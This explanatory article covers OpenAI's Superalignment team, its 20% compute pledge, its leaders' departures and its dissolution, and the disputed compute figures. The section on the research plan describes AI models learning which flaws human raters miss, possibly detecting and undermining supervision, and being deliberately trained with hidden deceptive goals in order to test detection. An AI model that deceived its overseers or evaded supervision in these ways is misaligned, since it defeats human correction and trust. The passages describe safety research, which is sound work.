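# OpenAI's Superalignment team: its leaders, the 20% compute pledge and its dissolution in 2024

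## The team, its leaders and what OpenAI promised in July 2023

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which worked from July 2023 to May 2024 on how people could keep AI systems much smarter than themselves under human direction. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it dissolved the team once both leaders had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received that share. People still dispute what OpenAI promised and whether it broke that promise.

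### Why OpenAI expected human supervision to fail

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and "compute" is the computing power these provide. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most mental work. *AISN 14*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue on the team's launch, explained that the term refers to breadth of performance. A superintelligence would be much more capable than any human. OpenAI deliberately chose the word "superintelligence" because it was unsure how fast the technology would move and decided to aim at the harder target. It thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

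The alignment method in use at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers from a model and pick the one they prefer, and the model trains on their choices. Leike, who had helped to develop the method, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in the summer of 2023 that it would stop working because it assumes that people can tell the better answer from the worse one. For most of what ChatGPT did in 2023, they could. But a person who rates a long and complicated program will miss some of the bugs, and training then rewards the model only for avoiding the mistakes that people find. In the worst case, a capable system learns from the ratings which flaws its raters overlook.

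OpenAI's announcement of the team, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), turned this into a flat prediction that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". A footnote added two more assumptions that might break down: that models would carry their good behaviour over from training into real use, and that they would remain unable to detect and undermine supervision.

### The two leaders

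Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. He had studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, and with Hinton and another student he built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs much better than most people had thought such networks could. He then worked at Google until 2015, when he left to help found OpenAI. According to *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), he played a key part in developing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. In July 2023 he made aligning superintelligence his main research focus.

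Sutskever described the task rather differently from the announcement. He told TIME that parents care deeply about their babies, so a more intelligent being can act in the interest of a less intelligent one, and he wanted to know how that "imprinting" works. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the month of the launch, Leike told Filan that Sutskever would ask whether a model loves humanity. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a commentary on another of Sutskever's interviews, also found that his emphasis differed from that of OpenAI's official documents, though it was compatible with them. In that interview, he spoke of control over a superintelligence only by analogy with preventing a nuclear reactor meltdown.

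Leike's background was closer to the daily work of alignment. According to *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, he took a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning and built early versions of RLHF at the AI company DeepMind. He joined OpenAI in 2021, where he became head of alignment and worked on ChatGPT, its forerunner InstructGPT and the alignment of GPT-4. His view of the task was more modest than the team's name suggests. He told Wiblin that neither he nor, he thought, anyone else knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps no human alive could work it out. He proposed to start with the next generation of models, which he called GPT-N+1. If people can align a system about as clever as the best alignment researchers, that system can help to align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, the researchers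 would need to trust the current system enough to use its help with the next.

### The research plan

OpenAI published the plan on 5 July 2023 under the names of Leike and Sutskever. The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by mid-2027. To succeed, according to a footnote, OpenAI would have to provide evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. Leike told Filan that the team should know within two years which techniques it would use, and within three should have nearly finished the system meant to do most of the remaining work. He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

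That system was the "automated alignment researcher", an AI able to do alignment research at roughly human level. Leike pictured it taking over one kind of task after another until it did 99% or 99.9% of the work. At 99%, the same staff could get through about a hundred times as much research. Some of the tasks, such as coding and running experiments, are ordinary machine learning, and he expected the industry to automate them anyway. The team would concentrate on the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight, and above all on whether people could trust the system's answers. A paper by such a system might recommend a technique that looks sound but actually gives the system, or a later one, more power. The team had already tried GPT-4 on useful alignment tasks and found that it was not clever enough.

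To align this first automated researcher, OpenAI set out three steps.

**A scalable training method.** Researchers needed a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge well. Part of the answer was "scalable oversight", which means using AI to help people evaluate AI. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes a program and another critiques it. A person who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once the critique points it out. The approach assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, which Leike believed was also true of alignment research. Filan raised the worry that training might produce critiques that only sound right to people. Leike accepted this and wanted to measure the effect. Researchers can plant a flaw in some work and count how often people with AI help find it. They can also train a model to tell flawed work from sound work, then check how often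 the same model's written critiques mention the flaw. A wide gap would mean that the model can detect problems its critiques leave out.

Oversight of this kind covers only the work that somebody looks at, so OpenAI also wanted to understand "generalization", or how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they cannot. Collin Burns led this work. In the early experiments, the researchers counted a problem as easy if a small model got it right, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the hard problems as well.

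**Validation of the resulting model.** The checks had to be separate from the training, because a model trained on a test will pass it whether or not it is aligned. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, such as responses to prompts that trick a model into a task it should refuse, and for signs of problems inside the network. It already had a prototype for the internal search, which used GPT-4 to explain what single neurons in the much older GPT-2 respond to. Leike admitted that most of the explanations were not very good. He did not think that reading a model's internals was strictly necessary or sufficient for alignment, but he thought it would be crazy not to try, since researchers can measure every neuron exactly.

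The team would stress-test its methods by deliberately training models to deceive and checking whether the methods caught them. Leike said the aim was to detect such models, not to repair them, and that the exercise risked creating the problem it was meant to prevent. The models' hidden goals would therefore be trivial, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a harmless command. He compared this to hiring someone to break into your building whose only task once inside is to shake your hand.

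The most awkward objection to the plan came from Filan. An automated researcher would have to be creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about misalignment, a combination that already sounds dangerous. Filan asked what would be left for such a system to solve if people could already align it. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical matter, and that the system could be useful on small, separate tasks without any long-term goals of its own. It could also be less capable than the best available model, since it would not have to compete in a market. This addresses the danger better than it addresses what would be left to solve. On that question, Leike said only that a superintelligence would bring many further problems, and that the final solution would probably look quite different from anything the team was doing.

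### What the pledge committed OpenAI to

Leike wanted to turn compute into alignment, as he put it. More chips would let the team produce better critiques, examine more neurons and eventually run more copies of the automated researcher. This was the reason for the compute pledge, which appears twice in the announcement, in different words.

In the summary at the top, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, it commits the same 20% "over the next four years" and gives the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It then calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and adds that "we expect many teams to contribute", including by scaling new methods up to deployment. On this wording, the compute is for the problem, so any team at OpenAI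 working on it could use the compute.

Leike took the broader view in 2023. When Wiblin suggested that the new team must have an extraordinary amount of compute per person, he replied that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". His group might invent a method, he said, and another group that was better at running things at scale might then use most of the compute. Speaking to Filan, he used both versions in a single sentence. A small compute allocation for the team would therefore be hard to reconcile with the summary line, but would not by itself show that OpenAI had broken the promise in the body of the text. Showing that would also require knowing how much compute other teams used on the same problem, and OpenAI gave no rule for what would count.

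The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike explained that this included everything the company could use at that moment and everything it had on order, so the amount was large but would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to about the same proportion as new capacity came in, Leike said that it depended how things went, and that he was fairly sure he could get more with a good plan. OpenAI also did not publish a schedule for using the compute within the four years.

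Much of the coverage left out the qualifier. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute, the Center for AI Safety wrote of "20% of OpenAI's compute", and a year later TIME described the promise as 20% of the company's total computing resources. These descriptions suggest an ongoing share of all OpenAI's compute, which the company had not offered.

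The pledge was large even on the narrow reading. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike called it the largest investment in alignment ever and probably more than humanity had spent on it until then. He told Filan that 20% was a compromise, high enough to show that OpenAI was serious and low enough that the company could still train state-of-the-art models.

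### Who joined, and where the idea came from

The team grew out of OpenAI's existing alignment group. One half of that group had worked on the company's current models, and after the success of ChatGPT that work moved to product teams, which Leike guessed had more than a hundred people. The other half, which had worked on problems that did not exist yet, became the core of Superalignment. Most of the old alignment team joined, along with researchers and engineers from elsewhere in the company. The announcement names one contributor besides its two authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired the following spring. Leike put the team at about 20 people in July 2023 and expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. By Kahn's count, it had about 25 when OpenAI disbanded it.

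An account of the team's origin did not appear until April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the article, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted long passages from it in *OpenAI #16*. According to those passages, Altman had talked of endowing a prize for alignment research, but over several meetings in the spring of 2023 he dropped the prize and argued for an in-house team instead. The passages do not explain why he changed his mind. They quote Leike, long after he had resigned in protest, as saying of the promise, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." In 2023 he had taken it as proof that the company meant what it said, and told Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to make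 the commitment.

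## The firing, the resignations and the dissolution, as those involved described them

Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, also sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, four months after the team's launch, he and other directors voted to fire Altman, the head of the company. Altman was back within days. Six months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team. Most of the public information about the reasons comes from the people involved. Some spoke in the week they left, others later testified under oath, and some had a grievance or a financial interest.

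### November 2023

On 1 October 2025, Sutskever gave a detailed account of the vote under oath to lawyers for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and most of the remaining board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

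The parts of the memo that the lawyers went through were mostly about honesty and management. In one part that touched on safety, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about a colleague's view of the safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded that he had heard this secondhand from Murati, who also supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. He had not thought to speak to the other people he named. His testimony is therefore better evidence of what he believed in 2023 than of what Altman had done.

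Tasha McCauley, another director who voted for the removal, gave similar reasons in a video deposition. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. She was one of the three directors who received Sutskever's memo, so the two accounts are not fully independent, although she also spoke of concerns from other senior staff.

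Sutskever changed sides on 20 November, saying he deeply regretted his part in the removal and threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he had reversed himself to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI's executives had told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. If Sutskever reversed himself to save the company, he gave up on the removal without withdrawing what he had written about Altman.

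Leike took a different position from his co-lead. Employees were circulating a letter calling for Altman's return, and Aschenbrenner told Patel in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview published in June 2024, that Leike was one of the two most senior people who did not sign it. Aschenbrenner said he felt pressure to sign but did not. He thought the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it.

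Reports conflict on whether Sutskever went on leading the team. Kahn, writing in Fortune, cited sources who said that he did not. A commenter under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running log of the events of May 2024 on an online forum, wrote that he had only stayed away from the offices and was working remotely. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, described him as barely visible after November. These accounts could all be true if Sutskever kept the title and worked from home while Leike ran the team. Sutskever, the team's most senior backer, had also just tried and failed to remove the chief executive, which probably made it harder for the team to get what it needed from the chief executive.

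### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The article described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters relied on one unnamed person, and it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

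Aschenbrenner said in the interview with Patel that the trouble began in 2023 with an internal memo he wrote on security. He thought OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and key algorithms were "egregiously insufficient". He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them on security.

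Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said the HR officer told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

The alleged leak concerned another document. A couple of months after the team's launch, Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He said people at OpenAI did this all the time. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders.

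When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already published a four-year planning horizon. That horizon was a deadline for solving alignment, not a forecast of AGI, but his answer is fair. OpenAI had said in the same announcement that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so readers of the announcement would have learned little from the line.

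In the spring of 2024 a company lawyer took him aside for a talk that, he said, soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought of AI progress, whether the government should be involved in AGI, what he had been doing during the November crisis, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI searched his files, found that he had shared the document, and fired him. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not at first remembered whom he had sent it to, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. It had promoted him only a few months earlier, with warm praise from Sutskever.

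The leak was the main charge against Aschenbrenner and the reason OpenAI gave employees for his firing. He did not claim that the security memo was the only reason, but he said the company had told him explicitly that it would have warned him for the leak rather than fired him if he had not already received a warning over the memo.

OpenAI did not comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a report on the interview in the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", and that it had told the board about the security incident before he joined.

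The first part of OpenAI's answer contradicts Aschenbrenner on the main point, unless OpenAI was separating his concerns from the way he raised them. It could say that it welcomed the memo and objected only to his going over the managers' heads. If his account is right, that distinction matters little, because he took the memo to the people whose job was to oversee those managers.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI may not disagree on the second part, because they were probably talking about two different events. Aschenbrenner said his incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already working at OpenAI, so the board cannot have heard of it before he joined. According to a note on the transcript, an item once linked at that point in the interview was not the incident he meant.

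OpenAI's answer did not address the HR warning, the questions about loyalty or the contents of the document he had shared. Its silence does not confirm his account, so these parts of the story rest on his word. He witnessed all of them first-hand, but he also has the most reason to present them favourably.

### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever's exit was friendly on both sides. In the announcement from OpenAI (2024), dated 14 May, Altman called him a dear friend and "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's path had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He praised Altman, Murati, company president Greg Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, who replaced him as chief scientist.

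Sutskever's farewell message is hard to reconcile with his memo of six months earlier. Farewell messages are weak evidence of what people think of their employers, and his later testimony is a better guide to why he left. He said under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, and did not attribute his departure to a dispute about safety or the team. He also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These ties gave him some reason to be gentle, but he still confirmed what he had written about Altman.

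Leike announced his resignation on 14 May, within hours of Sutskever's announcement the same day. Some sources give a later date because he explained his decision and criticised OpenAI only on 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024) wrote that day, in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, that he resigned a couple of days after Sutskever. But Hetzner had already reported on 15 May that Leike had posted "I resigned" on Tuesday 14 May.

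In that thread on X, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact as well as alignment. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which made crucial research harder and harder to get done.

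Leike's thread does not show what share of OpenAI's compute his team received, but readers soon inferred more about compute than he had written. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he wanted OpenAI to devote more "computing bandwidth" to safety, and concluded that the company had apparently not kept the 20% pledge. In Leike's sentence, "bandwidth" more naturally means the company's effort and attention. He gave no amount when he mentioned compute, and "sometimes" suggests that the shortage came and went. As the person responsible for the team's work, he was well placed to know that it was short of compute and that this held up research. He was also the best witness to his own reasons for leaving.

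At first, John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, was apparently going to take over the team, according to the forum log. On 17 May, the day Leike posted his thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research, and the company confirmed this. Aschenbrenner explained the closure to Patel by saying that OpenAI had "decided to take things in a different direction" after the personnel changes that followed the November crisis. Going by the public dates, the leaders resigned before the team was closed. Leike's thread fits that order, because he complained about priorities and resources, not about a decision to shut the team.

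Altman and Brockman replied jointly on 18 May. They thanked Leike, defended OpenAI's approach to safety in general terms, and said its safety work would have to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. According to the log, the reply "doesn't really say anything". That is harsh, but they did not answer Leike's specific complaint that his team had been short of compute.

### What people who left could say

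The silence or politeness of departing employees is hard to interpret because of the agreements OpenAI asked them to sign. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained one and reported on it on 17 May, in posts quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. The agreement barred signers from disclosing confidential matters, from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed.

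The pressure to sign came from equity, the company stake that made up part of employees' pay. OpenAI's exit documents included a provision allowing it to cancel equity that departing employees had already earned. Altman acknowledged this on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and offered to fix the agreements of former employees who contacted him.

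The log's writer was not satisfied by Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back equity, because a threat to cancel equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. The statement also seemed to conflict with reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April after losing trust in OpenAI's leadership, had given up all of his equity. And OpenAI had not yet said whether it would release former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

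Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had refused to sign and had given up equity worth close to a million dollars. His case was slightly different because OpenAI fired him just before any of the equity vested, but offered it to him anyway. Refusing left him free to describe his firing in detail. The fullest public account from inside the team therefore comes from someone whom OpenAI had fired and who was by then starting an investment firm based on his own forecasts about AI. Colleagues who had signed could not publicly support his account or call it unfair to leadership without risking a breach of their own secrecy terms.

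Leike's thread shows that at least one senior leaver criticised the company publicly within days of leaving. It is unclear what, if anything, he had signed by then. Readers also cannot tell from Sutskever's warm farewell whether an agreement influenced it.

### The testimony of May 2026

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and two witnesses discussed the team. Sutskever testified on 11 May. He confirmed that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote, and that Altman had set executives against each other, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Wired reported that he also testified about the Superalignment team's long-term importance.

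Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee whom Musk's lawyers called to testify, had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She said it had closed both her team and Superalignment and had offered their members the chance to find other jobs there. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

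Her evidence, which comes from outside Leike's team, supports his description of a shift towards products, but it is less reliable on dates. Piedmont Exedra reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both teams, but the company had dissolved Superalignment that May. Either she or the reporter treated the two closures as one. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of compute, and said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This was her view of OpenAI's purpose, and it does not help to establish how much compute the Superalignment team had.

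The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, tried to limit discussion of such questions. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. They still came up, as when the computer scientist Stuart Russell listed dangers from discrimination to job losses in court, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. But the jury had to decide whether OpenAI and its leaders were liable to Musk for departing from the company's charitable purpose.

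On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his lawsuit, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, Fortune reported. The court therefore did not rule on the merits of Musk's claim, on whether Sutskever had been right about Altman, or on how OpenAI had treated the Superalignment team.

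## How much computing power the team received

Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, but he gave no amounts, and OpenAI's allocation records are not public. The best evidence comes from two press investigations. Fortune published one within days of the team's closure, and the New Yorker published the other almost two years later. Both found that the team received far less than 20%. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it was keeping its promise, but by then it described the promise differently.

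### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

OpenAI allocated computing power through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers with a new project could request "flex" compute, which was GPU capacity beyond their budget. Kahn described this system in Fortune on 21 May 2024, after speaking to about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They told him that the regular budget gave the team far less than 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

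The refusals are important because they show that the team kept asking for more compute than it got. Otherwise, its low budget might only have meant that a new group of 20 or 25 people couldn't make good use of a fifth of a large company's chips in its first few months. One source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish a paper in December 2023 on weaker models supervising stronger ones. OpenAI presumably turned down requests from other teams too, since no AI company has as many chips as its researchers would like, but it had publicly promised compute for this team's problem.

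Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said the team's access to compute got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sources said that when Sutskever stopped working day to day, the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over its compute allocation. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

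Both accounts could be right, because an allocation can start low and then fall further. All the sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the shortfall began before the fight over Altman, which may have made it worse but cannot explain all of it. OpenAI had not given the team the promised 20% even while Sutskever was its chief scientist, a board member and the team's co-lead.

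### One to two per cent

An April 2026 New Yorker article, as quoted by thezvi, cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it as saying that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, well short of the 20% pledge. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips" (a cluster is a large group of chips that work together). Newer chips do more work per hour, so if the four people were counting chips, the team's share of OpenAI's computing capacity was even smaller than 1% to 2%. If they were counting work done or money spent, the figure may already account for the age of the hardware.

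Other outlets lost some of this detail when they repeated the story. Tech Brew reported that the team got around 1% to 2% "on the oldest hardware", which implies that all of the team's compute, not just most of it, was on that hardware. It also left out that the number came from four people's estimates.

The New Yorker also estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. By that estimate, 1% to 2% of the same stock of chips would have been worth roughly $50 million to $100 million or more. That is a lot of hardware for about 25 researchers, which helps explain how the team could run real experiments with far less compute than it had expected.

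The magazine reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, and noted that OpenAI disputes this. In the quoted passages, OpenAI does not dispute the estimate of 1% to 2%. This does not confirm the estimate, because a company can leave a number unchallenged for many reasons.

According to the same passages, Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike spoke to the magazine for the article and may have been the source for this exchange. If the account is accurate, one of the executives who decided on the team's compute did not expect OpenAI to deliver what Leike was asking for. The account also supports the one Fortune source who said the problem went back to the beginning. Murati may have meant only that one team would never get a fifth of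 the compute, in which case she may still have thought OpenAI could meet a broader version of the promise.

Aschenbrenner told Patel in June 2024 that "there was a decision to not keep that commitment", which he mentioned along with the changes that followed the November crisis. He thought people could reasonably debate how much compute the team should have had, but he objected to OpenAI breaking a promise it had made publicly and used to recruit people. He argued that a company that wants long-term safety research done has to set resources aside in advance, because a new product will always seem more urgent. In his view, OpenAI had understood this and still put the more urgent work first.

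He was on the team until April 2024 and said he had pressed OpenAI's leaders to keep their public commitments, so he was in a position to know. But OpenAI had fired him, and because he introduced the subject by referring to existing press reports, it is hard to tell how much he was adding to them.

These accounts agree on the main point, and nobody quoted in them said that the team received anything near a fifth. But they are less independent than they look. The team was small, and some of the six people who spoke to Fortune may be among the four who spoke to the New Yorker. Aschenbrenner could be in either group, or both. Most of the sources were anonymous, so readers cannot check who could have seen the budgets. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both, which is believable given the exit agreements that OpenAI was using. People who worked on or near a team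 that lost its resources also have an obvious reason to remember the shortage as severe. Even thezvi, who thinks OpenAI plainly broke the promise, found the New Yorker article mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

The estimate of 1% to 2% is less certain than the conclusion that the team received far less than 20%. Even if the true share was several times higher than the sources reported, the shortfall would still be large. The doubts about the sources don't make it likely that the team received 15% and its members remembered 2%.

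### Three ways to count 20%

OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%, so falling far below that figure did not necessarily break the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing work a year.

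| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

All three readings fit the wording of the pledge, but the first would give the team four times as much computing power as either of the others. It requires OpenAI to set aside a fifth of the chips for the whole four years, while the other two require only a fifth of one year's computing, which OpenAI may spread out over time.

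Suppose that OpenAI bought more chips and used 150 units of compute in the first year. A team with 1% to 2% of that would have had 1.5 to 3 units, which is much too little to meet the pledge on the first reading, still too little on the second, and more than enough on the third.

The example also shows why the New Yorker's percentage cannot be compared directly with the 20% in the pledge. The four people's figure was a share of the company's compute, which changes as OpenAI buys and retires chips, while the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had used 250 units in the first year instead of 150, a 2% share would have been 5 units, enough to meet the second reading. A 2% share would have met the first reading only if the company had used 1,000 units, ten times what it had secured.

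OpenAI might also have used less compute than it had secured, since Leike had explained that "secured" included chips on order. If many of those chips had not yet arrived, OpenAI might have used only 60 units in the first year, and 1% to 2% of that would have been 0.6 to 1.2 units. Kahn's sources avoided this problem by comparing the team's allocation with the compute secured as of July 2023, but they gave no figure.

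OpenAI could reasonably have left most of the compute until late, because the plan was to build an automated researcher and then run many copies of it, which would take far more chips at the end than at the start. But a company following such a plan would normally tell the team, and would have little reason to keep refusing its requests for extra chips in the meantime. Late delivery also fits poorly with how OpenAI's staff presented the pledge. AIwire quoted Leike as saying at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", an odd description of a promise that might give the team 1% a year until 2026.

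On the late reading, OpenAI could still meet the pledge, because the four years end in July 2027. As the company grows, doing so would take a smaller share of its compute each year. If the company in the example used 2,000 units in the fourth year, the 17 units it still owed would be less than 1% of that year's compute.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

Kahn's article soon drew a US Senate letter (2024), dated 22 July, in which Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company would keep its promise to give AI safety research 20% of its computing resources and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating to safety research.

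The senators cited the original announcement, but in summarizing the pledge they left out that the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with the much wider field of AI safety. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI answered no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV (2024) reported. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over a multi-year period, and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". He did not specify an amount of compute or a schedule in that passage. Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

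Kwon's company-wide reading of the pledge had some basis. Although the summary line of OpenAI's announcement suggested otherwise, the body promised the compute to work on a problem, not to a team, and Leike had read it that way at the time. When Kwon gave this reading a year later, the team no longer existed, so OpenAI could claim to be keeping the promise only if the pledge applied to the whole company.

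The change of purpose is much harder to defend. The 2023 pledge was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In the same announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks including misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. Kwon and Altman spoke of safety in general, which would cover all of this. If OpenAI can count its existing work on product safety, it could meet much of the pledge without doing anything new about superintelligence.

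Some work on current models could fairly count toward the pledge. OpenAI had said in 2023 that other teams would help scale new methods up to deployment, and a technique for supervising a current coding model might also be a test of how to supervise a more capable one. But checking a chatbot for bias could not count, at least on the 2023 wording.

The timing also became vaguer, changing from "over the next four years", which gave OpenAI until July 2027, to "a multi-year period", which has no end date. Altman's post also no longer limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured. Taken literally, that would make the promise larger, because OpenAI was still adding chips. He probably did not mean to enlarge it, since Kwon had written "had secured" a day earlier.

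OpenAI's answer and the press reports could both be true if the team received 1% to 2% and other groups used enough compute on the same problem to make up the rest. In the invented example, those groups would have had to supply 17 to 18.5 units in the first year to meet the first reading, but only 2 to 3.5 units to meet the second. The larger amount is hard to believe, because most of OpenAI's old alignment team had joined Superalignment and it is not obvious who else would have been using so much compute on superintelligence. The smaller amount is possible, but outsiders cannot check it.

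### Figures published since then

A limited search found no later accounting of OpenAI's total compute for safety. OpenAI published two sets of compute figures in 2026, and the first includes a 20% figure that readers could easily mistake for the pledged 20%.

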